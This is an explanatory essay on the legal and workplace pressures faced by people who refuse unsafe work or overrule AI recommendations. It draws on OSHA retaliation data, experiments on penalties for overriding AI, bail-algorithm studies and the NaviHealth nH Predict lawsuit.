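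Deborah Scott, a dialysis assistant at a medical center in Duluth, was six months pregnant and in preterm labour when she learned that pregnant women should avoid a sterilising chemical she worked with. Her obstetrician also ordered her to avoid it. When she refused to return to the unit, management put her on unpaid leave. She avoided the chemical, but her family lost her income. Hilgert's title refers to this choice between hazard and hardship.

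He chose these cases to support an argument, so they can't show how often refusals end badly. He argues that refusal rights are hard to use wherever employers can dismiss people freely, and that the workers who did best had a union contract. In the early 1970s, contracts covering more than 1.9 million American employees recognised a right to refuse unsafe work or to ask for relief from it.

Even then, labour arbitrators, who settle disputes under such contracts, usually applied the rule "work now, grieve later". An employer normally had to justify punishing someone, but when a worker had refused an order as unsafe, the employer had to prove only the disobedience. The worker then had to show that the refusal was proper. Some arbitrators softened this over time. In a 1974 Canadian case, a steelworker refused to knock loose debris from overhead with a poker after a falling brick had hit his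 partner's arm. The arbitrator found that there was a danger, partly because the crew could do the job more safely from the roof. Like the water utility's crews, the steelworker could point to a better method.

### What happens to complaints

An American worker punished for a safety complaint or a protected refusal has 30 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). The worker can't bring a federal retaliation case alone. If OSHA's investigators find reasonable cause to believe that the employer retaliated, government lawyers decide whether to sue on the worker's behalf, as the law firm Conn Maciel Carey explains in *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*.

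In fiscal year 2025, OSHA received 14,125 retaliation complaints under all the laws it enforces and opened 3,352 cases, partly because some complaints belonged with another agency. Even 14,125 complaints is very few for a country with well over 100 million employees. If one employee in a thousand suffered retaliation over safety in a year, that would be more than 100,000 people. Some of the difference between that figure and the number of complaints is due to states that run their own safety programmes, which completed another 1,279 investigations.

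The latest full breakdown of outcomes that OSHA had on its website in May 2026 was for 2023. These are OSHA's results for OSH Act cases over the six fiscal years from 2018 to 2023, added together:

| Outcome | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA upheld the complaint | 105 | 0.8% |
| The parties settled | 3,443 | 26.6% |
| OSHA dismissed the complaint | 6,966 | 53.8% |
| The worker withdrew it | 2,443 | 18.9% |

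Roughly one worker in four who files a complaint gets something, nearly always through a settlement, which might mean getting the job back or only a modest payment. The pattern goes back at least to 2005–2014, when OSHA dismissed 58% of complaints under all the whistleblower laws it enforces and upheld 2%, according to Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws*.

A complaint of real retaliation can still be dismissed if the worker missed the deadline or lacked proof, or if the investigator did a poor job. In 2010 the Labor Department's inspector general found 80% of OSHA's retaliation investigations inadequate, and most had skipped basic steps such as interviewing witnesses, according to a press release on Common Dreams, *Inspector General Rips OSHA Whistleblower Program* (2010). Some complaints are surely unfounded, but nobody knows how many.

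Complaints also take a long time to resolve. Under the OSH Act, the Labor Department is supposed to notify the worker of its decision within 90 days, but OSHA's open cases were 151 days old on average in 2025, down from 187 the year before. OSHA credits the drop to special teams that worked through the oldest cases.

The improvement may not last. Full-time staff on these cases fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025. OSHA has asked for only 76 in 2027 because it wants to transfer enforcement of 24 of its 25 anti-retaliation laws to a new Office of Civil Rights and keep only the OSH Act. It still enforced all 25 at the end of July 2026, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *National Whistleblower Day Highlights Worker Protections Against Retaliation* (2026).

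A remedy with these odds would not change the database engineer's calculation much, even if it covered her. If she expected to recover everything she lost in one case out of four, her expected loss from refusing would fall by a quarter. Her threshold for refusing would fall from 25% to about 19%, still far above the 1% the company should want.

### Proving that the refusal was the reason

To win a retaliation case, a worker has to show that the employer knew about the refusal and harmed them because of it. An approver can easily show that the employer knew, because the refusal is on record. But a manager who gave the approver a poor rating will say it was for slow work, and may believe it.

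Managers often have mixed motives. Suppose a manager gives an employee a low rating partly because her refusal annoyed him and partly because he thought she was slow. Under the OSH Act, she loses if she would have received the same rating without the refusal, however annoyed he was. Several other US laws, including those on financial fraud and trucking, favor the employee more. Under these laws, she need only show that the protected act contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

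The easier test does not appear to have led OSHA to uphold more complaints. In 2023 it upheld 2 of 114 complaints under the financial law and none of 333 under the trucking law. But the comparison is rough, because the cases differ and employees under those laws can go to court themselves if OSHA is slow to decide.

When ratings are discretionary, retaliation can be hard to prove in any one case even if it is common, and no change in the legal test fully solves this. Suppose refusing raises an engineer's chance of a poor rating from 20% to 35%. Of every 100 engineers who refuse, 35 get a poor rating, but 20 of them would have got one anyway. The chance that refusing caused any particular poor rating is therefore 15 in 35, or 43%. With no other evidence, a judge who asks whether retaliation is more likely than not would have to rule against all 35, including the 15 who were rated poorly because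 they refused.

Statistics would help only in a large company. If ten engineers refused and four got poor ratings, twice the normal rate, that could still happen by chance about one time in eight. Individual employees also rarely see their colleagues' ratings.

Some cases have better evidence, such as a threatening message or a punishment that follows within days. ECI's earlier research found that the first retaliation usually comes within three weeks of a report, soon enough to look suspicious. But retaliation often continues for a year or more, and by the time of an annual review the manager can cite other reasons. The 30-day deadline runs from each punishment, so an engineer who works out in March why she got a bad rating in January is too late. Conn Maciel Carey advises employers to document every decision that goes against an employee. Those records protect honest managers, but they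 can also help dishonest ones defend retaliation.

A company can punish refusals without anyone meaning to. If it rates engineers by how many changes they approve each month, each refusal lowers the engineer's score, and the manager can truthfully say he applied the same formula to everyone.

### When the danger is to somebody else

The larger obstacle for approvers is that these laws mostly cover dangers to workers, while AI-driven actions usually endanger patients, customers or the public. If the engineer refuses to approve the deletion, she isn't preventing an injury to herself or a colleague, so neither the US regulation nor Ontario's law covers her. Hart, the nurse who refused to give fluids, was also protecting someone other than a worker, because the danger was to his patient's lungs.

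A British tribunal applied this limit literally in the case of Richard Gizbert, a London-based correspondent whom ABC News fired after he declined another assignment to a war zone. He won compensation for unfair dismissal, but the tribunal held that he had not exercised a right to refuse dangerous work, because he had stayed in London and "was thus in no danger". An approver working at a desk is also in no danger, so a tribunal could deny them this protection on the same ground.

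Gilbert Pugliese's refusal was much closer to an approver's. His job at a steel plant in Cleveland included pushing a button that would send hundreds of gallons of waste oil into the Cuyahoga River. He refused, and the company suspended him for five days. It considered getting rid of him but feared that his colleagues would revolt. Two years later, after OSHA had been created, a foreman ordered him to push the button again. Hilgert writes that Pugliese's union fought for his job only after local media embarrassed it into doing so. Pugliese kept his job, and the company had to find another way to dispose of its oil. He was protected by his contract and his colleagues, because safety law did not cover a refusal to pollute a river.

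Some American laws reach further. OSHA's other 24 statutes cover fields such as food, consumer products, health insurance and finance, and many states let employees sue if they lose their job for refusing to break the law. These laws help an approver who can point to a violation, but a risky database change may be legal.

Transport law comes closest to what approvers need. Truck drivers may refuse to drive a vehicle if they reasonably fear it will seriously injure them or the public. The Federal Railroad Safety Act protects employees who inspect or repair equipment or track and refuse to authorise its use because it is hazardous. This gives them a legal right to withhold sign-off, even when the danger is to passengers. The other conditions are as strict as those in the OSH Act regulation, including an imminent danger of death or serious injury and no time for another solution. The enforcement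 record is also no better. In 2023, OSHA closed 177 complaints under the railway law, many of them unrelated to sign-off. It upheld one, and another 31 ended in settlements.

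## Do managers penalise people who overrule an AI, and are those people usually right?

Employment law seldom covers an approver who refuses in order to protect somebody else, so the consequences of refusing depend largely on managers. Researchers have begun to study how people are treated when they overrule an AI, using experiments. Some results suggest that people lose money by overruling it, and others that following it too often damages their reputation.

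### Bonuses for following the AI

The experiment closest to the approver's situation has the fewest published details. Mirko Kremer of the Frankfurt School of Finance and Management ran it with Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam of ESMT Berlin. In a laboratory, decision-makers received a recommendation from an AI model and could follow it or use their own judgment. A manager then set each decision-maker's bonus. According to a press release on ResponseSource, managers paid less to people who did not follow the recommendation, even when those people knew better and got a better result. Decision-makers responded by following the AI against their own knowledge, and their decisions got worse.

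Some managers could see all the recommendations, some saw one, and some saw none. A manager who never saw a recommendation can't have punished anyone for ignoring it, so comparing bonuses across these groups would show how large the penalty was. The press release doesn't include that comparison, the number of participants or the size of the bonus cuts, and the paper is available only on request. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations, even when correct* repeats the release without adding figures. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how common or large such penalties are.

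Gaskell's blog post *Managers Punish Employees For Not Using Gen AI To Make Decisions*, which seems to describe the same experiment, adds that managers were especially likely to penalise an override that turned out badly. Both accounts could be right, because managers may have cut bonuses after good results, but more often after bad ones.

A manager who does this isn't necessarily biased against human judgment. Suppose half of the people who overrule an AI have relevant information that the AI lacks, and their decisions turn out well 90% of the time. The other half act on a hunch, and their decisions turn out well 40% of the time. After a bad result, the manager should think there is only a 14% chance that the person had such information. After a good result the chance is 69%, so the person may still have been lucky. A manager who asks for the reason behind the override has much less need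 to guess. Gaskell reports that the researchers similarly recommend that organisations help managers evaluate the reasons for departing from the AI.

The theoretical model introduced earlier, in which a person is penalised more for a mistake that goes against a recommendation, predicts that people will respond as Kremer's decision-makers did. Suppose a doctor normally loses 10 points for a mistake, but loses 15 if she made it against the algorithm's advice. She should then overrule the algorithm only if she thinks it is more than 60% likely to be wrong. If she thinks it is 55% likely to be wrong, she will follow it against her own judgment. An algorithm that recommends tests in uncertain cases will therefore lead her to order too many, and its designers could compensate by making it recommend fewer. When an AI agent proposes a database change, the extra penalty instead discourages caution,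 because it applies if the engineer wrongly refuses the change.

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi tested how payments affect people's responses to a machine's advice about whether defendants will reoffend. Paying participants to follow the advice made them more responsive to it, but paying them for correct predictions or for avoiding a particular kind of error did not. A company that rewards engineers for the number of AI changes they approve may therefore get more approvals without convincing anyone that the changes are safe.

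Rewarding independence can also backfire. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested incentives designed to make people rely less on AI advice. A dynamic incentive reduced overreliance and improved the joint performance of people and AI, but with a static incentive people pursued the reward at the expense of good decisions. A company that paid engineers a fixed sum for each refusal could have a similar problem.

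### Who gets the blame when a person and an AI err together?

An engineer who approves a harmful change may hope people will blame the AI agent that wrote it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) tested where people place the blame in four online experiments with 1,801 participants. Everyone read about a bank employee who processed loan applications with either a colleague or an AI system. An internal investigation then found the team responsible for a mistake without identifying who had made it. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much of the responsibility was the employee's rather than the partner's. In some experiments they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged somebody else.

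| Experiment | Mistake | Employee judged | Partner was an AI | Partner was a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 48 | 41 |
| 2 | Falsified financial information | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
| 2 | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| 3 | Loans customers couldn't repay | Oneself | 59 | 48 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| 4 | Discriminatory lending | Oneself | 56 | 45 |

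In every comparison, the employee got more of the blame when the partner was an AI. The seriousness of the mistake made no clear difference. Participants in the second experiment rated the AI as less autonomous than a human colleague, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. They seem to have reasoned that the AI was doing what somebody had set it up to do, while the employee could have questioned it.

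The participants judged imaginary mistakes, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their analyses in advance. In the first experiment, people who imagined working with an AI still gave it slightly more than half of the responsibility. Nobody in these stories overruled the AI, so the results can't show whether a bad override attracts more blame than a bad approval.

They do suggest that people can't easily shift blame onto an AI. This raises the engineer's personal loss from approving a harmful change, which gives her a reason to refuse. If her loss grew in the same proportion as the blame for falsified information, it would rise from two months' pay to about two and a half, and her threshold for refusing would fall from 25% to 20%.

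### Overruling an AI to look competent

People may also overrule an AI because they fear looking as if they add nothing to it. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models workers who make forecasts with an algorithm's help. Skilled workers have better information than the algorithm and should sometimes override it, while unskilled workers have worse information and should always follow it. An observer who knows this will take an override as a sign of skill, so unskilled workers sometimes override the algorithm to pass as skilled.

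Unskilled workers can be tempted to overrule an algorithm to look skilled. Suppose half of the workers are skilled and overrule the algorithm in one case out of five, and the rest never do. An observer who sees a worker follow the algorithm in one case should put the chance that the worker is skilled at 44%, while a worker who overrules it must be skilled. An unskilled worker could therefore pass for skilled with a single override, at least until the observer learns how the forecast turned out. An override becomes weaker evidence of skill as unskilled workers overrule the algorithm more often. If they did so in one case out of ten, an override would put the chance of skill at only 67%.

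Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, found evidence of this kind of concern among people doing paid work. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to categorise 50 blurred images each. For each image, workers chose one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "bicycle", and then saw an AI's recommendation. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. He told the workers, truthfully, that the AI was right 85% of the time. He also told them that 30% of them would get a second job at double the pay, based partly on ratings from a human resources specialist.

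The specialist would see how accurate each worker's final answers were and, for two-thirds of the workers, how often they had switched to the AI's answer. When switching was visible, workers switched on 26.2% of the images instead of 30.5%. On images where the worker and the AI disagreed, the rate fell from 64% to 56%. Accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

The workers did not become better at choosing when to overrule the AI. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. Almog also randomly cancelled 14% of the switches in the data from workers whose switching was private. Their gain from the AI's help fell to almost exactly that of the workers whose switching was visible, so the additional overrides were in effect random.

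The workers had little reason to expect a penalty, because they knew the specialist had instructions to consider only who would be most accurate in another round of the same task with the AI's help. Almog assured some of them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork, but they cut back on using the AI as much as the other workers did.

Their fear had some basis, because workers also marked each other down for using the AI. Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, with a payment that depended on picking accurate workers. On average, three additional switches to the AI's answer lowered a worker's rating slightly more than one wrong answer did. Almog also cites an experiment by Haiyang Yang and colleagues in which physicians judged peers who relied on generative AI to be weaker clinicians.

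Almog asked workers which quality they wanted their public feedback to emphasise. Of those who expected the feedback to reveal whether they used the AI more than average, 26% chose confidence in their own judgment, compared with 12% of those whose AI use would stay private.

These freelancers differ from an approver because nobody wanted them to agree with the AI on any particular image. The specialist saw only an overall rate of switching. The engineer's manager wants the change approved tonight and will see a refusal that holds up a specific piece of work.

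This difference may explain how Kremer's result and Almog's could both be true. An employee may look obstructive if she overrules the AI in a case that matters to her manager, but unnecessary if she never overrules it. She could satisfy both pressures by rejecting trivial changes, which the manager would hardly mind, and approving urgent ones. Her record would then show many refusals, but few in the cases where refusing could do the most good. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it is a reason not to treat a high override rate as proof that a refusal right works.

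*Algorithm Augmented Work* (Allen and Choudhury, 2022) studied IT support workers who resolved problems both with and without an algorithmic tool. The most experienced workers were best equipped to notice when the tool was wrong, but they also tended to reject its advice when it was right, because they felt more accountable for what might happen if they accepted it. Experience raises the expected loss from a bad approval, much as the risk of losing a licence does for a nurse. Frequent refusals by a senior employee may therefore reflect good judgment, excessive caution or both.

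### Are overrides usually right?

If people sometimes overrule an AI for the sake of appearances, a manager can reasonably ask whether their overrides deserve protection. The best-known evidence against overrides comes from a paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* studies judges deciding whether to release defendants on bail. An algorithm predicted the risk that a defendant would misbehave if released, and the judge could ignore it.

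Such decisions are hard to judge because a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody finds out whether the judge or the algorithm was right.

Economists address this problem by comparing judges who see similar defendants but differ in strictness. Suppose one judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and 9 of them misbehave. A more lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 16 misbehave. If both judges would rank defendants in the same order, the lenient judge's 20 additional releases led to 7 additional cases of misconduct, which suggests that about 35% of the people whom only the strict judge detained would have misbehaved if released. Angelova and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method to estimate how the algorithm would have done in the judges' place.

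Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and there were some signs that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm didn't have and were less likely to overreact to striking events.

Hiring managers did worse than an algorithm at choosing people who stayed in the job, according to a study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li reported in Carrier Management (2015). The study covered 15 companies that had made more than 300,000 hires for jobs such as data entry and call-centre work. Applicants took a test of their skills, personality and fit for the job, and the algorithm turned their answers into a colour-coded recommendation. But length of stay is only one measure of a good employee, and a manager might knowingly choose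 someone who works faster and leaves sooner.

Almog's freelancers also lost accuracy by trusting themselves. None was as accurate alone as the AI, and all improved with its help, but when their switching was private, only about a quarter were more accurate than the AI alone. Almog cites Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's review of many experiments, which found that people working with an AI are especially likely to do worse than the AI alone when the task is a decision and the AI is already better than they are.

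People may keep making poor overrides because their work gives them no chance to notice that the overrides are poor. De Véricourt and Gurkan modelled someone who has to learn from experience whether a machine makes better decisions. In ESMT Berlin's account of the model, Gurkan says that people lack opportunities to learn this unless they always consider the machine's advice. For example, a judge who always detains a certain type of defendant never sees whether any of them would have returned to court.

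Practice at overruling may still have some value. University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024) describes a study in which 161 people did online tasks that simulated work with an AI. Those who could overrule the AI early on became more motivated and understood complex tasks better. That is a reason to let people make some mistaken overrides when little is at stake.

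### When a mostly mistaken refusal is worth protecting

Refusals can save a company money even when most of them are wrong, so the bail study doesn't justify discouraging them in general. In the database example, a delay costs $20,000 and losing the records costs $2 million. If the engineer refuses 100 changes and only 2 would have destroyed the records, she is wrong 98% of the time, but her refusals cost the company $2 million in delays and save it $4 million.

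Detaining someone who would have come back to court is a serious harm, so a judge who is usually wrong can't claim to have erred on the side of safety. Hiring the wrong person is less serious, but it still leaves the company with a worse employee than it could have had.

The evidence against overrides applies most directly to people who replace the AI's decision with their own, as judges and hiring managers do, and less to people who ask for a check before something irreversible happens. The engineer, for example, only needs the change to wait until somebody has tested the backup. But waiting can also do harm. Hart, who refused to give fluids to a patient flagged for sepsis, would have put her in danger if he had been wrong and nobody had found her another treatment.

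The engineer's refusals still have to be better than chance. If only one change in a thousand is harmful and she refuses at random, 100 refusals will cost $2 million and prevent $200,000 of losses on average. Her refusals save more than they cost if more than 1% of the changes she rejects are harmful. That is much easier than being right most of the time, but she could fail to reach 1% if she refuses mainly to look independent.

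A company would also struggle to find out whether she meets the standard, because it would have to test every change she refused. Even if 300 refused changes all turned out to be harmless, the company could only just rule out, with the usual 95% confidence, that 1% of her refusals prevent a disaster. At 50 refusals a year, reaching 300 would take six years, and by then the AI agent and the database would both be different. Angelova and colleagues could evaluate judges because courts produce many similar cases and misconduct is fairly common.

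Average accuracy is an even poorer guide in unfamiliar cases. An algorithm that predicts well for thousands of ordinary patients may do badly for one with a dialysis catheter if its data don't include the catheter, which a person at the bedside can see.

But people can use this argument to justify almost any override. The judges presumably thought the defendants they treated differently were exceptions, yet most of the judges were no better than random at finding real exceptions. Experience doesn't fully solve the problem, since the experienced IT workers rejected good advice along with bad.

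A company can deal with this by separating two things a refusal right may include, protection from punishment and the final say. Evidence that overrides are often wrong is a good reason to have somebody check the engineer's objection, and to run the change if the objection is unfounded, but a much weaker reason to cut her bonus. If she loses money whenever a check finds nothing, she will stop raising her least certain doubts, and with a threshold of 1%, most of the refusals the company needs are uncertain ones.

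The protection can't be unlimited, because a manager has to be able to say that someone who blocks every change without reading it is not doing the job. But a manager who simply dislikes being refused can say the same thing, so it helps to judge a refusal by what the approver knew and checked at the time.

### Errors that pass without any pressure

Protecting people who refuse also does nothing about errors that nobody notices. Holstein et al. (2026) point out that people often rely on AI advice even when their own judgment would give a better result. This is compatible with the evidence that judges and freelancers trust themselves too much, because a person can accept bad advice in one case and reject good advice in the next if they can't tell good advice from bad.

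Better AI may make the first of these errors more likely. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models how companies should combine people and AI in work such as recruitment. As the AI improves, its overseers have more reason to leave the decision to it, and if it seems too good, they may stop thinking about its recommendations altogether. A company that wants the best joint result may therefore have to weigh the quality of the AI against the effort its staff will make.

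If an engineer needs ten minutes to check an AI agent's change properly and one change in ten is faulty, she finds a fault about every hour and forty minutes. If the agent improves until one change in a thousand is faulty, finding one takes about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work. For most of that month, her careful reading makes no visible difference, and colleagues who read only the summaries finish sooner with the same results. She may start reading only the summaries too, even if no manager has asked her to hurry.

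## What happens to staff who may overrule AI in hospitals, insurers and software teams?

In the bonus experiments, managers in a laboratory judged people who had departed from an AI's advice. NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, employed case managers who could press for longer rehabilitation. Their supervisors judged them partly by how far their patients' stays exceeded an algorithm's prediction. The company disputes what this meant for patients and staff, and a lawsuit about the algorithm is still before a federal court in Minnesota.

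### The tool and the target

NaviHealth manages care for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar people in a database of six million, using details such as diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function. It estimates how long the patient will need nursing home care and gives a target discharge date. Ross and Herman reported that it predicted 17 days for a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes. Traditional Medicare typically covers up to 100 days after a three-day hospital stay.

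Several former employees found the algorithm helpful for understanding what patients needed. One supported it because patients generally want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. The employees complained about how managers used the prediction after Optum, another part of UnitedHealth, bought NaviHealth in May 2020.

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, case managers had a goal in 2022 of keeping stays within 3% of the predicted days. In 2023 the goal became less than 1%. NaviHealth calculated the figure across all of a case manager's patients, so if the algorithm predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to be under 101 days. The goal appeared in one case manager's written performance goals and in a presentation that tracked a group of case managers month by month. The group met the target early in 2023 and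 missed it in the summer.

The change from 3% to 1% may have been less severe than it looks, because the 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. Suppose ten patients are each predicted to stay ten days, and one leaves after two. If that stay counts like any other, the other nine can together stay nine days longer than predicted without exceeding the 1% limit. But counting short stays also means that a case manager's figures improve when a patient becomes too ill for the nursing home and returns to hospital.

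### How a target can cancel discretion

The target allowed a case manager to seek more days for any particular patient but limited how often she could do so. One case manager had 27 patients. If the prediction for each was 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and 1% of that is about four and a half days. A single patient who needed five more days would use up the allowance for all 27, unless others left early. A 3% target would have allowed nearly 14 days.

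One patient's chance of a longer stay therefore depends partly on how quickly the others recover. A case manager whose figures are good in January can support an extension without consequences for herself, but if she has used up her allowance by June, she has a reason not to support one for an equally ill patient.

She could also miss the target without making any mistakes. Suppose she handles 300 patients a year, the algorithm is right on average, and the days each patient needs vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of seven days. Even if she gets every patient exactly the right number of days, her total will typically land about 2.4% above or below the prediction by chance. She will miss a 1% target in about one year out of three, and a 3% target in about one year out of ten. She can reliably meet the tighter target only by ending some stays too early.

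A NaviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said that if case managers missed it, supervisors would look more closely at possible reasons, but would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee on it alone. The target makes more statistical sense for the whole company than for one employee. Across 100,000 patients, chance would typically move the total by only about 0.1%, so a 1% overrun would be unlikely to be due to chance. Whether one case manager meets the same 1% target depends on luck as well as her work.

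The target was also one-sided, because a case manager could miss it if her patients stayed too long but not if they left too soon. UnitedHealth had a legitimate reason to look for unnecessary days, since long nursing-home stays are expensive and can expose patients to infection. But because the target counted only excess days, the company could not use it to check whether case managers were cutting the unnecessary ones.

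### What happened to case managers who missed the target

Former case managers said they risked discipline and possibly dismissal if they missed the target, even when Medicare's rules justified the additional days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist and the only one who gave her name, said NaviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the length-of-stay target, and for filing documents late. The company had first put her on a performance plan and given her chances to improve.

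Lynch blamed the late paperwork on her caseload. The case manager with 27 patients had recently had 40. In a 40-hour week, that would leave one hour per patient, including meetings, phone calls and records. But because NaviHealth had two reasons to dismiss Lynch, her case isn't proof that it would have fired her over the length of stay alone. The internal documents are good evidence that the target existed. The evidence that NaviHealth punished people for missing it comes from a handful of former employees, too few to show how often it happened.

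Managers also applied pressure short of dismissal. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that too many of her patients were appealing against decisions to stop paying for their care. Another time, a man recovering from knee surgery still could not manage the stairs at his home on his predicted discharge date. A manager told Lynch to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. The nursing home's director of rehabilitation replied that he was 78 and that it would not be safe. Lynch thought Medicare's rules probably didn't support a longer stay, so the manager may have been right about coverage, but she still had to ask a question she found humiliating.

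If a nurse argued that a patient was not safe to leave, a NaviHealth training document told case managers to point out that the prediction was based on similar patients around the country and then ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" NaviHealth said the document was meant to draw out evidence from nursing homes. The question is reasonable if the person asking will accept a good answer, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever disagrees with the algorithm, much as Thiokol's engineers had to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.

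Even a successful objection might extend payment by only a few days. One former case manager said a supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that NaviHealth could review the case again. She said another denial followed "99.9% of the time", which is an impression rather than a count. NaviHealth replied that there can be good reasons for repeated denials, for example when workers have since installed a ramp at the patient's home.

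### Who could keep a patient in care?

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February with sworn statements from managers, describes the job differently. It says case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, are nurses or therapists who can approve further care themselves but can't deny it. If a coordinator can't establish that a patient still needs the care, she refers the case to a medical director, a doctor who reviews the patient's records and decides without relying on nH Predict. The company says coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help choose review dates, but set the schedule by their own judgment.

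If this is correct, a coordinator has more power than the former employees described, because she can keep a patient in care without anyone else's agreement. Any performance target that discouraged her from approving care would therefore matter more, although UnitedHealth argued that coordinators' targets were irrelevant to the lawsuit because coordinators never deny care.

Suppose 100 patients are due for review. A coordinator approves further care for 80 and refers 20 to doctors, who deny half of those, so 10 patients lose their coverage. If a target makes her refer 40 instead, and the doctors still deny half, 20 patients lose it. The doctors might deny a smaller share because the additional patients are sicker, but the total will rise if they deny any of them. Every denial would still come from a doctor who had not looked at the algorithm. UnitedHealth's claim that only doctors deny care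 and the former employees' claim that the algorithm led to denials could therefore both be true.

UnitedHealth offered to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they denied. NaviHealth has about 122 medical directors, and the documents would address a concern about their incentives, but not about those of the roughly 1,500 coordinators who work on continuing stays.

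Other NaviHealth staff, the clinicians who reviewed requests to start rehabilitation, were explicitly barred from approving them for most patients who already lived in nursing homes. They had to send these requests to doctors, who almost always refused, according to one current and one former employee. NaviHealth rejected that description but said it did not know its denial rates. It said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor.

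In November 2023 managers suddenly lifted many of these restrictions. "You tied our hands so tight," one employee told Ross and Herman, describing the surprise among staff. NaviHealth attributed the change to an internal review, although it came shortly before federal audits of such practices. An auditor can easily see that a rule against approving certain patients removes clinicians' discretion, but a percentage in a list of performance goals is easier to overlook because the written permission to approve stays the same.

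### What the lawsuit alleges

The families of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth on 14 November 2023, the day Ross and Herman published their story about the 1% target. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Healthcare Dive reported his family's claim that UnitedHealth stopped paying for his nursing home after two and a half weeks, against his doctors' advice, and that the family then paid up to $14,000 a month until he died a year later. UnitedHealth said the lawsuit had no merit.

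The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth disciplines and dismisses employees who deviate from the algorithm. The complaint cites the press reports as its source, so it doesn't independently confirm them. Former employees had said that missing the target put them at risk of discipline, but the complaint goes further and alleges that those who deviate "are disciplined and terminated". Elsewhere it makes the claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but may not yet be able to prove.

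The complaint also alleges that the algorithm has a 90% error rate, based on its claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed through appeals and court-like hearings. But people who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't. The complaint says only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, although it takes that figure from a study of a different type of insurance. If two patients out of 1,000 appeal and both win, nobody learns whether the other 998 denials were correct. A reversal also shows that a coverage decision was wrong, not necessarily that the algorithm's prediction was wrong. The 90% figure therefore can't show how often case managers were right when they disagreed with the algorithm.

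Rulings on individual patients provide better evidence, but only about those patients. Dolores Millam broke her leg in 2020, and the algorithm predicted a 15-day stay. Her insurer, UnitedHealthcare, stopped paying shortly after the predicted end date, when she still could not put weight on the leg. An outside reviewer sided with the insurer. A judge later found that UnitedHealthcare had given no good reason to stop and should pay for her whole stay of nearly three months. The ruling does not show whether a case manager had objected.

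### What the court has decided so far

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its contract, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make decisions about care. The plaintiffs are patients and their families, so the court does not have to decide whether NaviHealth treated any employee unfairly.

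NaviHealth's treatment of its employees still matters as evidence, and the plaintiffs asked for documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined them. UnitedHealth objected, partly by citing *Carlson v. BNSF*, a 2021 railway case in which the plaintiff had argued that bad performance reviews pushed employees into improper conduct. The court in that case called the link "too remote and speculative" to justify handing over personnel records.

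The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents going back to November 2017 on evaluation, pay and discipline for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about care after hospital. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused to make the company produce every NaviHealth employee's disciplinary records. She considered changes in staff incentives and discipline after the company adopted nH Predict to be directly relevant, but left for later the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. Her order allows the plaintiffs to look for evidence of pressure but does not find that there was any.

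UnitedHealth must also name the coordinators and medical directors involved in denials for 300 members of the proposed class, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The plaintiffs could then question people whom journalists had not selected. The court later extended the deadline for the documents from 30 March to 29 April, as Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*.

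These records may still omit milder retaliation. UnitedHealth Group told the court that managers' notes are not part of personnel records, so an employee's file may not include an informal reprimand or a question about whether they need retraining. But with about 1,500 coordinators, the plaintiffs could test whether those whose patients stayed longer than predicted got worse ratings. The same comparison would be nearly useless for a team of ten engineers.

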